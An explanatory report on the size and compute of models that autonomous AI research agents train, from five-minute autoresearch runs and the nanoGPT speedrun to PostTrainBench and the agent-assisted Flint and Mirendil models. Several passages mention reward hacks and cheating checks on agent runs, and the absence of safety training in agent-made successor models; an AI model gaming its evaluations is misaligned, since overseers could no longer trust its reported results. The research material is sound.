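# How large are the models that autonomous AI research agents can train?

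## What counts as an AI agent training a model, and how is the size of a training job measured?

A research agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a command line and a web browser, that plans experiments, writes code, runs it and acts on the results over hours or days. Such an agent can train another language model as one of its experiments. During 2026, several university and company groups published systems in which agents do this without a person steering each step. The trained models range from small networks that train in minutes to new versions of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and train further) with hundreds of billions of parameters. A successor model is any model from a training job that an AI agent designed or launched, whether or not it replaces that agent.

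The size of these training jobs is a rough guide to how close AI systems are to building better AI systems by themselves. It also affects how capable the resulting model could be if nobody thought to train it to be safe. But "size" can mean at least six different things here, and the resulting figures can differ by a factor of a million.

### The vocabulary of training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage of text. Pretraining, or training from scratch, starts with random weights and adjusts them over a large body of text until the predictions are good. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. The base checkpoint is the copy developers save after pretraining and before any further training, when the model can continue text fluently but is still bad at following instructions.

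Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the network further on worked examples, typically questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's score with those of the rest of the group.

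Either method can update every weight or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 16 adds a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix. Together these have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original number. Weight merging averages the weights of two or more models that descend from the same base, and it needs no training.

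### The research loop

In each turn of the loop, the agent proposes a change, edits the code or the data, launches the training job, evaluates the resulting checkpoint, and keeps or discards it.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from ByteDance and three universities, formalizes how an agent trains models. At step t, the agent uses the history of everything tried so far, H_{t−1}, to pick a recipe r_t, which fixes the data, training method, settings and starting checkpoint. In notation, r_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}), where π stands for the agent. Running the recipe produces a model, M_t = Exec(r_t), and testing the model produces a set of benchmark scores, Eval(M_t). The model joins a pool of checkpoints from which later recipes may start, and the scores and notes join the history. The aim is to find the model with the highest true capability, but the agent observes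 only noisy scores on a finite set of questions.

One cycle from the campaign of Zhou and colleagues illustrates these steps. Four agents, each a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, were post-training Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight base model with four billion parameters. At hour 10, one agent's fine-tuned model scored 49.7 on the six development tasks. The agent read every answer that had hit the length limit and found that most of those on logic and code repeated the same phrase over and over. It had started GRPO, but 25 steps had not reduced the repetition. The agent concluded that GRPO was training on answers sampled with some randomness, which rarely loop, whereas the evaluator always chose the most probable next token on five of the six tasks. It stopped the job and changed the training code to generate a quarter of the practice answers the evaluator's way. Looping answers now scored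 zero, so training discouraged them. Twenty steps later, loops on a small validation set had dropped from 86 to 18, and at step 40 the model scored 57.3 on the full evaluation. The agent kept the change, and its three teammates copied it within hours.

Agents in such a loop spend most of their time waiting for jobs to finish. In that campaign, they were idle for 87% of their session time. At the median, a turn of agent work lasted 4 seconds, a GRPO job 1.6 hours, and a full evaluation 26 minutes.

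The last step, keep or discard, is difficult because an agent that always keeps the best score will also keep lucky scores. When the agents re-tested 23 of their best checkpoints, 19 had scored higher the first time than on average afterwards, though only by about 0.4 points across the group. With a tiny model, the solution is to repeat the run. Shi, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A-Evolve-Training*, an Amazon report on agents post-training a 30-billion-parameter model, that at their scale every repeat is a full training run. Their system therefore discards even its winning checkpoints. Each round starts from the same workspace and carries forward only a written search policy and a log of findings.

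### How much of the loop the agent runs

An AI research agent can change the code and data used to train a model. Most of the software that has tuned training runs over the years can't, so it doesn't count. Classical automated machine learning, as Shi and colleagues describe it, searches over learning rates and similar settings inside a pipeline that people fixed in advance. Published agent systems differ a good deal in which parts of the work they leave to the agent.

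In the narrowest arrangement, the agent improves a working script. In autoresearch, a small public code repository, the agent edits a single training file and each run lasts five minutes. People supply the goal, the data preparation, the first version of the script, the evaluation and the GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that runs the training). The agent has freedom within that file, including over the network's architecture, but people have already made sure that the script runs.

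*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the wider task of building the whole pipeline. Each agent gets a base checkpoint, a target benchmark and ten hours on one GPU, but no starter code, training data or settings. People still choose the goal and the test, and they use a second language model to check for cheating.

Agents can also run campaigns of many jobs over days or weeks, using each result to decide what to do next. The four agents in *Athanor* ran 500 jobs in 104 hours. They had a one-sentence instruction to raise the development score of a model post-trained from Qwen3-4B-Base as high as possible. Shi and colleagues ran four rounds over several weeks, with eight agents in each. In each round, one agent repeated the baseline to measure noise and the other seven tried different kinds of change.

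The campaigns gave agents more autonomy over the research than the ten-hour task did, but relied on as much preparation by people, if not more. Shi and colleagues' agents began from a workspace that people had checked by hand, with a base checkpoint, a data pipeline, and training and evaluation code that already worked on the cluster. The *Athanor* agents got starter code for fine-tuning, GRPO and merging, a pool of 447 public datasets, an evaluator they couldn't alter, and 32 GPUs, and an operator moved them to new machines when the platform took the old ones back.

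The operator gave no research advice but did affect the research. For almost 16 hours, the agents read each other's files but shared no checkpoints. The operator then told them that the final result would count the team's best submission, a rule their documents had left out. An agent first fetched a teammate's checkpoint 56 seconds later, and from hour 21 every new best score came from a model that combined several agents' training. "Autonomous" in this literature usually means that no person chose the experiments, though people may still have shaped the conditions the agents worked under.

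### Measures of size

People most often quote the total parameter count, which determines how much memory a job needs and therefore the minimum number of GPUs. Updating every weight with a standard optimiser takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a 500-billion-parameter model needs 8 terabytes, the full memory of a hundred 80-gigabyte GPUs.

Total parameters can overstate the computation, though. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 500 billion parameters might use 50 billion for any one token. It needs enough memory for all 500 billion, but the amount of arithmetic depends on the 50 billion. With LoRA, the number of parameters that the job updates can be under 1% of the total. Saying that an agent "trained a 500-billion-parameter model" therefore tells readers almost nothing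 about how many parameters the model used per token or how many the job updated.

To get from parameters to computation one also needs the number of training tokens. The standard approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, counting a token again each time the model trains on it. The six comes from simple bookkeeping. Running a token forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, costs about twice as much, which adds 4. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same rule and substitutes active parameters in the case of a mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations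 for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The 6ND estimate needs two adjustments for the jobs that agents run. LoRA saves much less computation than its small number of updated weights suggests, because every token still has to pass forward and backward through the frozen network. It skips only the step that calculates changes to the frozen weights, which reduces the total from about 6ND to about 4ND. Reinforcement learning adds computation because the model must first write the answers, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, including answers that training never uses.

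Publications on research agents often give hardware time instead of token counts, and then the conversion is

C = GPUs × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chip's theoretical speed that the job achieves. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large distributed training runs. Nvidia's H100, the GPU in many of these experiments, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format usual for training. At 40% utilisation one H100 in one hour does

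1 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

So a ten-hour run on one H100 performs at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Jobs in the *Athanor* campaign held GPUs of a similar class for 3,086 GPU-hours, which converts to 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is an upper bound, because training took only 54% of the available hours, with most of the rest going to evaluation and generating training text, and many GPUs sat nearly idle during GRPO until the longest answer in a batch was finished. Counting only the training hours gives about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and even that assumes 40% utilisation throughout. The total covers the whole search, in which an average job used about five GPU-hours.

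Dollars are the easiest unit to understand but the least stable, because the total depends on the price assumed for GPU time. Rank and colleagues assumed $2.50 to $3 for an hour on an H100 in March 2026, while Zhou and colleagues used $3.49, the median rental price in October, for a GPU of the same class. At the October price, the *Athanor* campaign cost about $10,800 in GPU time, plus $1,074 to run the language models that did the research (inference). Leaving out inference would have understated the total by 9%.

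### Added and inherited compute

None of these measures is enough to determine how much of a model an agent made. That requires separating added compute (the computation used in the agent's own training job) from inherited compute (the computation others had already used to produce the agent's starting checkpoint).

Suppose one agent trains a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens. A second agent takes a 500-billion-parameter model that its developer pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes all the weights on 4 million tokens of new examples. Both models are dense, meaning that every parameter is active for every token.

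| | Tiny model from scratch | Huge model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 500 billion |
| Tokens in the agent's job | 20 billion | 4 million |
| Added compute | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| GPU-hours at 40% utilisation | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Possible schedule | 1 GPU for 8.3 hours | 128 GPUs for 4 minutes |
| Inherited compute | none | 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The second job's model has 5,000 times as many parameters, but the first job uses 5,000 times as many tokens. Both jobs add the same amount of compute, though the second model's total compute is nearly four million times greater. The second model would also be far more capable, but almost none of that capability would come from the agent's work. Total compute is therefore the better guide to what a successor model could do in the world. Added compute, reported with the details of the job, is the better guide to how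 much model-building an agent can manage, and a single ranking can't measure both.

Epoch AI records a model's total training compute, including the pretrained base, and lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The European Commission compares the two. Under its indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes legally responsible for the result as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tune in the table used less than a millionth of that threshold. Even at its ceiling, the compute for the whole *Athanor* campaign is about 6% of what the Commission calculates for its 3.8-billion-parameter example.

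Neither column counts some of the compute that agents inherit. All four *Athanor* agents built their first training sets mainly from one public collection of reasoning traces, which its publishers had generated with a stronger model. The agents were forbidden to call a stronger model and never did, but they still benefited from the compute behind one. The Commission's method does not count the compute used to generate such public synthetic data or to train any teacher model. It also excludes exploratory experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans". It is unclear from the wording whether that exemption covers failed experiments whose lessons went to an AI agent.

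### Where safety training comes from

Safety post-training is post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, accept correction and behave as its developer intends. It requires data and scoring rules made for that purpose, which pretraining doesn't provide. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in human text, which contains both refusals and instructions for doing harm, so a base checkpoint can produce either.

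Whether a base model refuses or complies can depend on the first few tokens of its answer. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed those tokens and let the model continue. In a case study on safety, different openings led to distinct patterns of refusal and compliance, which matched different types of document in the training data. The same group used mathematics to show how direct this link can be. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of a model's training data, and accuracy on answers that opened with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. A base model therefore learns some refusing behaviour from text, but nothing in it makes that behaviour dependable.

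An agent whose goal is a benchmark score has no reason to train a model to refuse dangerous questions. The six development tasks in *Athanor* covered mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step action, so a model that answered every dangerous question would have lost no points.

Safety behaviour can still get into a successor model in other ways. A developer can design the pretraining data to encourage it. *Beyond Safe Data (2026)* tests base models whose pretraining included regular safety reflections. Attacks meant to draw out harmful text succeeded 1.0% or 2.9% of the time, depending on the version, against 9.9% for an ordinary base model. An agent can also start from a checkpoint that somebody else has made safe, though how much of the safety behaviour survives further training is less certain. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization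 in LLM Agents (2026)* reports that 84% of the gain from added safety training persisted through helpfulness training in tests of models acting as agents. Its researchers had expected most of the gain to be wiped out, as earlier work on chat models had found. They had to add the safety training themselves because their starting models scored poorly on these tests despite earlier safety post-training.

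Safety can also be the goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten specific faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). One agent post-trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the trained checkpoint came close to the released model's scores on those ten faults. With so little data needed, cost is a poor explanation for leaving safety training out. The result covers only faults that the researchers had already named and could measure, and they don't extend it to alignment in general.

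## How large are the models that agents train from scratch?

A model trained from scratch uses no compute from earlier training, so its size shows fairly directly how much model-building was done. In public experiments where agents ran the work themselves, most models have had between 50 million and 124 million parameters. The largest budget in such an experiment would suit a model of about two billion parameters. Two startups have trained much larger models, one with 40 billion parameters and the other with more than 100 billion, but in both cases people worked alongside the agents.

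### Five-minute training runs

The smallest of these models come from autoresearch, a repository in which an agent edits a single training file. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) proposed in March leaving an agent with one GPU overnight and reading its log of experiments in the morning. The code is a cut-down version of nanochat, an open-source pipeline of about 8,000 lines, and keeps only the pretraining. According to Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* (2026), nanochat covers every stage of building a small chatbot, from pretraining to the chat window.

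The default network has eight layers and about 50 million parameters, some 40% of which sit in lookup tables that need almost no arithmetic. In five minutes an H100 can train it on around 500 million tokens. The only score is bits per byte on validation text:

bits per byte = −(1/B) Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and B is the length of the text in bytes. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the score fair between models with different vocabularies, because longer tokens are harder to guess but a given text contains fewer of them.

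Five minutes at 40% utilisation is 300 s × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night, so a night's research uses about as much compute as one ten-hour PostTrainBench job. The agent can change the size of the network, but a larger network processes fewer tokens in the time limit. The limit therefore favours models that learn quickly over models that would be better after a day of training. The results also depend on the hardware, since a faster GPU fits more training into five minutes and may favour a different model.

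In the project's best-known run, an agent spent about two days tuning a 12-layer nanochat model and found roughly 20 changes that lowered its loss. The same changes also helped a 24-layer model, and together they cut the time nanochat needs to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The 11% saving is modest, but it is encouraging for anyone hoping to apply research on small models to large ones, because the changes also worked in a network twice as deep.

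*autoresearch* (2026), from An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, calls the project "the most stripped-down working instance of recursive self-improvement", which stretches the term. The agent improves a recipe for training a model far too small to do the agent's own job, and the agent is no better at research on the hundredth experiment than on the first, except that it has a longer log to read.

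### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a longer-running test of the same skill. It is a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) traces the contest to a video showing how to train such a model in about ninety minutes. Contestants get eight H100s, start from a network with 124 million parameters, and have to bring its average loss on held-out web text down to 3.28. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so an average of 3.28 means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability of e^−3.28, or about 3.8%.

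The target is fixed, so progress means reaching the same quality with less work, not building a more capable model. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, or from 6 GPU-hours to 0.19. Some of their ideas are now used outside the contest, including Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights) that was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, Chinese open-weight models thousands of times larger.

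This long public history makes the speedrun useful for comparing agents with people. In 2025, agents did badly at it. In each of the 19 tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, the agent got the training script from one record and had to reproduce the next record, an improvement people had already found. In some versions the agent also got a hint, ranging from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper. The best agents still recovered less than half of the speed-up that people had achieved.

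By early 2026, four official records credited an AI agent. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting called the window size, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. The other contributions included a more efficient calculation of the loss and better use of the GPU's memory. All four made training faster, but none was as big an idea as Muon. The records are also hard to interpret because each had a human co-author, and nobody disclosed how many attempts had failed or how much compute the agents had used.

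The contest appeals partly for practical reasons. Recursive, a startup that wants to automate AI research, tested its system on autoresearch and other small problems. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, the company explains that it wanted clear metrics, fairly low variance and evaluators that it could harden against reward hacks, which are tricks that raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Of these advantages, large pretraining runs have at most a clear metric. An agent that needs hundreds of attempts will also do best on problems where each attempt takes minutes.

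### 153 attempts at the human record

The most thorough public test of agents on the speedrun is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The company, which sells computing and training services, made 153 runs with 18 AI models. Each run used eight H200 GPUs, which are similar to H100s but have more memory, and could last several days.

These runs used a version of the contest that is only about the optimiser. The score is the number of training steps, or weight updates, that the network needs to reach the target loss. The starting script takes 3,290 steps and the human record stands at 2,600, which leaves a gap of 690. An agent's result is the share of that gap it closes:

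share closed = (3,290 − agent's best) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranks first on Prime Intellect's results page, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, with 2,726 steps. It removed 564 of the 690 steps, or 81.7%. The table shows selected results, using each model's best run.

| Model running the agent | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Share of gap closed | Experiments | Days |
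|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (in Moonshot's own software) | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 713 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

Much of Fable 5's lead came from persistence. After a day it had closed 41% of the gap, only a little more than Opus 5, and it took another week to double that. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than any other agent on the list but closed less than half as much of the gap as Fable 5. An agent's choice of experiments and its interpretation of the results evidently matter more than the number of experiments it can run.

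The ranking is uncertain because the runs lasted for different lengths of time, and several were still going when Prime Intellect compiled these figures. The models also ran at different effort settings and in different agent programs. Kimi K3 closed 52.2% of the gap in one agent program and 45.8% in another, a difference almost as large as the one between some neighbouring models in the ranking.

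Closing 81.7% of the gap doesn't mean that Fable 5 did 81.7% of what human researchers can do, because the first steps cut from the baseline are the easiest, and the last 126 may well be harder to cut than the 564 before them. Human contestants had also discussed their methods in public for two years before the agents tried the task, so some of the useful ideas were probably in the agents' training data. Since the score counts steps, an optimiser that does more arithmetic at each step can win without reducing the total compute used for training.

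Fable 5's best run held its eight GPUs for nearly nine days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours, which would be 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is a lot of compute, but the agent spread it over 811 experiments of about two GPU-hours each. By the end, it had a much better optimiser and a model roughly as good as the smallest GPT-2.

### Small models that fix software

Loss is a convenient target for an agent, but it is not always a good guide to what a model can do. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) starts from a case in which models that better predicted whole transcripts of coding agents at work did worse on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The mismatch came from the terminal's output, which fills much of a transcript but which the agent doesn't write. When prediction error was measured only on the agent's own commands, it ranked the models in the right order.

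SWE-PreTrain uses that narrower score to choose architectures and training settings. The score is the bits per byte on the arguments of tool calls, which are the commands and edits that an agent sends to its computer, in 495 sessions from 66 software projects absent from the training data. The models start from random weights and train only on transcripts of agent sessions, making one pass over about 1.76 million sessions, or 63 billion tokens.

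Chai trained models in four sizes, from 22.8 million to 905 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent the vocabulary. It tested them on 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests. The smallest model solved 3 tasks, while a conventional model of the same size solved none. The largest solved 34, while its conventional counterpart solved 25. These tasks are easy for the benchmark, because Chai kept only those that at least three small nanochat models had already solved. In one success, the smallest model took 25 tool calls to make a fix that the bug report had suggested, which was to have a Python library return a copy of a dictionary instead of a reference to it.

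The result is still surprising for such a small model, which has only 56.3 million parameters even with the vocabulary tables included, slightly more than the default autoresearch network. The training data explains much of the result. The transcripts came from Claude Code and several other coding agents, which run on language models vastly larger than Chai's. Chai describes the training as having no teacher, which is technically right because no larger model scored or guided it. But through their data, the small models still benefited from the compute used to train larger ones, as the models in the *Athanor* campaign did.

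Agents contributed more to the model's settings than to its overall plan. Chai calls the improved settings the "swarm recipe" and describes the process of finding them as autoresearch. But the score that guided the search came from Chai's own earlier work, and the basic architecture came from Inkling 2 Mini, a model that Thinking Machines Lab released in November. The 905-million-parameter model is therefore good evidence that agents can help find a better recipe at that size, but weaker evidence about whether an agent could have built the model alone.

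Training the largest version took about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND rule (6 × 905 million parameters × 62.88 billion tokens), or about 240 hours on one H100. That is thousands of times the compute of an autoresearch experiment.

### What can an agent build with 16 GPUs in a day?

PreTrainBench, a benchmark from December 2026, leaves much more to the agent, which chooses the model's size, architecture and training data. The agent has 16 H100s for 24 hours and open internet access. PreTrainBench then scores the finished model on 22 benchmarks. The model built by Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 35.6, and the one built by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 34.7. Some human-built reference models scored higher than these two, and others scored lower.

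How large a model makes sense on that budget? Sixteen GPUs for 24 hours is 384 GPU-hours, and at 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, the total comes to

C = 384 × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The agent can spend this on a bigger model or on more text. The usual compromise is the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model from 2022, which puts the best balance at around 20 training tokens per parameter. Setting D = 20N in C = 6ND gives

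C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(C / 120) = √(5.5 × 10²⁰ / 120) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁹.

The model has about 2 billion parameters and is trained on 43 billion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, training needs 34 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single H100, so the model's size is limited by compute rather than memory.

The estimate assumes that the GPUs train at 40% utilisation throughout, which would be hard for an agent to achieve because it also has to collect data, write the code, try out ideas and leave time for evaluation. If these tasks take half the budget, the best size falls to about 1.5 billion parameters, because it grows only with the square root of compute. Inefficient code also lowers the best size. AICrossSim's *LLM Pretraining*, a tutorial from a project that simulates new computing hardware, reports that training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 22 tokens per parameter took 1.4 days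 on eight H100s. This implies about 17% utilisation. At that rate, the best size for the full PreTrainBench budget would be 1.4 billion parameters.

Agents can write efficient training code, though. In another project, an agent working in a loop wrote an entire training framework with no manual edits, and the framework reached 44% utilisation on 64 H100s. It was then used to pretrain MiniCPM4-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model with an existing design.

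An agent could also use a mixture-of-experts design to train a model with many more total parameters for the same compute, although such models are harder to train efficiently. A model with 34 billion parameters, 2.1 billion of them active, would need roughly 550 gigabytes of memory, well within the 1,280 gigabytes on 16 H100s. The estimate that the budget can support two billion parameters therefore counts only active parameters.

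A model half or twice the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends usually ends up only slightly worse for the same compute. SWE-PreTrain's largest model had 69 tokens per parameter, more than three times the recommended ratio.

For comparison, *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a 3.8-billion-parameter language model that one person wrote in the evenings as a hobby. Training took 43 hours on eight rented B200s, the generation of Nvidia GPU after the H100. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, a collection of general language tests, compared with 0.2565 for the largest GPT-2.

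| Training job | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One autoresearch experiment | 50 million | 0.5 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Largest SWE-PreTrain model | 905 million | 63 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Compute-optimal model on PreTrainBench's budget | 2.1 billion | 43 billion | 5.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Vergnes's model | 3.8 billion | 65 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

*The compute figures are estimates from 6ND, except for autoresearch and PreTrainBench, which use GPU time at 40% utilisation.*

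At the October rental price of $3.49 an hour, PreTrainBench's 384 GPU-hours would cost about $1,340. So the most generous public test of unaided pretraining gives an agent computing worth a little more than Vergnes spent, though on older chips that do less for the price. The agent has one day for everything, including the programming that took Vergnes many evenings. Models trained on these budgets show what agents do with about a thousand dollars of computing, but they are weak evidence of the largest job an agent could handle.

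### Finding a recipe or inventing one

Elie Bakouch has objected that PreTrainBench's open internet access may reward agents for finding a good recipe instead of inventing one. People have published detailed accounts of how to pretrain a two-billion-parameter model, down to the exact data mixture. An agent that finds the best of these and follows it carefully could beat one with better ideas of its own.

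Scores on an open-internet benchmark will partly depend on what people have published online, which is a fair objection if the benchmark is supposed to measure research ability. A better training recipe can help more than a larger cluster. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report from a company developing coding models, describes a base model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. If Magic published everything needed to repeat that, the next round of agents on PreTrainBench might score much higher without being any better at research.

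But human researchers mostly work this way too. Copying accounted for most of the progress in the first 77 speedrun records, even though the contestants were competing to be original. Ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas adapted from elsewhere gave another factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest gave another factor of 1.6.

The objection also matters less for the question of size. An agent that can find a published recipe, assemble tens of billions of tokens and keep 16 GPUs busy for a day has built a model, regardless of who thought of the method. A successful copy is as relevant as an invention to the worry about what an agent could train if left alone with a cluster, but it is much weaker evidence that agents will push AI beyond what human researchers know. Running the same agents with and without web access would help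 to separate copying from invention.

### Larger models, with people in charge

Much larger models trained from scratch appeared in October 2026, from companies that combined agents with human researchers. Recursive's Flint, a mixture-of-experts model for writing code on a laptop, has 40 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion for each token. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that a "small team of people and agents" built it from scratch in under four months.

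The company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, worked on most stages. It started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and tried different numbers and widths of experts. Flint's final shape had the best projected balance of speed and coding ability among the designs the system tested. After training, the system looked for ways to store the weights in fewer bits. It went against common practice by compressing the output layer to 4 bits, then recovered most of the lost accuracy by training the compressed model to imitate the original. The finished version scores within 0.7 points of the uncompressed one. The system also wrote the low-level code that runs Flint on Apple and Nvidia hardware.

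The headline of Constantin (2026), *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, is stronger than Recursive's own claim. Recursive says that the Eureka Machine "helped develop nearly every part" of the process, so people could still have done much of the work. The company's most detailed examples are about choosing the architecture and making the finished model run fast, and the second of these is not part of pretraining. Recursive does not describe an agent that was given a cluster and produced Flint on its own.

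Training a serious small model like Flint takes far more compute than anything in the unaided tests. With 2.5 billion active parameters, each trillion training tokens takes 6 × 2.5 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is 27 times the whole PreTrainBench budget, and modern models of this kind commonly train on many trillions of tokens. Flint is also far more useful than a GPT-2. 杨 (2026), in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, reports that it scored 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, a set of difficult software tasks.

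The largest model in this group is Mirendil-Base, which the Californian startup Mirendil announced a day after Flint. DoNews' *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that it has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. One researcher and a group of agents built it in three and a half months for less than $10 million, starting from an empty code repository and general-purpose libraries. They trained it on public code and web pages, without using synthetic data or imitating another model, which makes it a clearer example of training from scratch than SWE-PreTrain.

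Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and tracked down the faults. The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust, and stepped in at critical points. 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, adds that the company does not consider the project fully autonomous. The 99% figure measures only the share of code that agents wrote. A researcher who writes no code can still make the few decisions on which a run of this size depends, such as when to stop experimenting and commit most of the money.

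The full $10 million would have bought 2.9 million H100-hours at $3.49 an hour, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The real figure must be lower, since the budget also paid for the agents and the data processing, but this upper limit is more than 7,000 times PreTrainBench's. That budget could plausibly produce a strong base model, since Magic spent around $4 million on its largest run and beat every open-weight base model it tested at predicting held-out text.

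Mirendil's own evidence of quality is also based on prediction loss. Mirendil-Base had an average loss of 0.222 on seven unseen code repositories. Of the five large models in DoNews' comparison, only Kimi K3 did better, at 0.193. GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron all did worse. The comparison somewhat favours Mirendil-Base, because it specialises in code and the other models don't. Chai's backwards ranking is another reason for caution, since predicting text well and finishing a programming task are different skills.

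杨 reports that by late October, Mirendil had also completed 80% of the training of a larger version and 19% of an even larger one. Mirendil-Base was still a base checkpoint, and the company planned to begin its post-training next, including alignment work.

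## How well do agents post-train small open models on a single GPU?

An agent that starts from an existing base model can produce a far more capable model than it could train from scratch on the same hardware. PostTrainBench, the usual test of this, gives an agent one GPU, ten hours and a base model with at most four billion parameters. In March 2026, the best agent closed about a third of the performance gap between the base models and the post-trained versions their makers had released. By November, an agent had closed about two-thirds of it. These fractions overstate how close the agents came, because each model they train has to do well on only one benchmark.

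### Ten hours with a base model

Rank and colleagues pair four base models with seven benchmarks, so a full test takes 28 runs. The models are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The benchmarks cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA), short Python functions (HumanEval), function calling (BFCL), creative writing (ArenaHard-Writing) and medical conversations (HealthBench-Easy). Function calling means turning a plain-language request into an exact command for another program.

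At the start of a run, the agent gets the base model, the name of the target benchmark, a script that scores a model on that benchmark, a timer and open internet access. It may not train on the benchmark's own questions or answers, edit the scoring script, or fine-tune any model except the one provided. The agent finds or writes training data, trains the model, tests it and tries again, then leaves its best checkpoint in a folder. A second language model then checks the run's code for cheating. If it finds any, the run gets the score of the untrained base model.

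In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's performance on HumanEval. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a LoRA script, and filtered out exercises that contained any of more than 70 function names from the test. It then started training on 203,178 examples, but the job hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% done. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a training run, and traced an error to a missing configuration file. The resulting model scored 28.7%. A last attempt with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in language model fees and up to $30 for the GPU.

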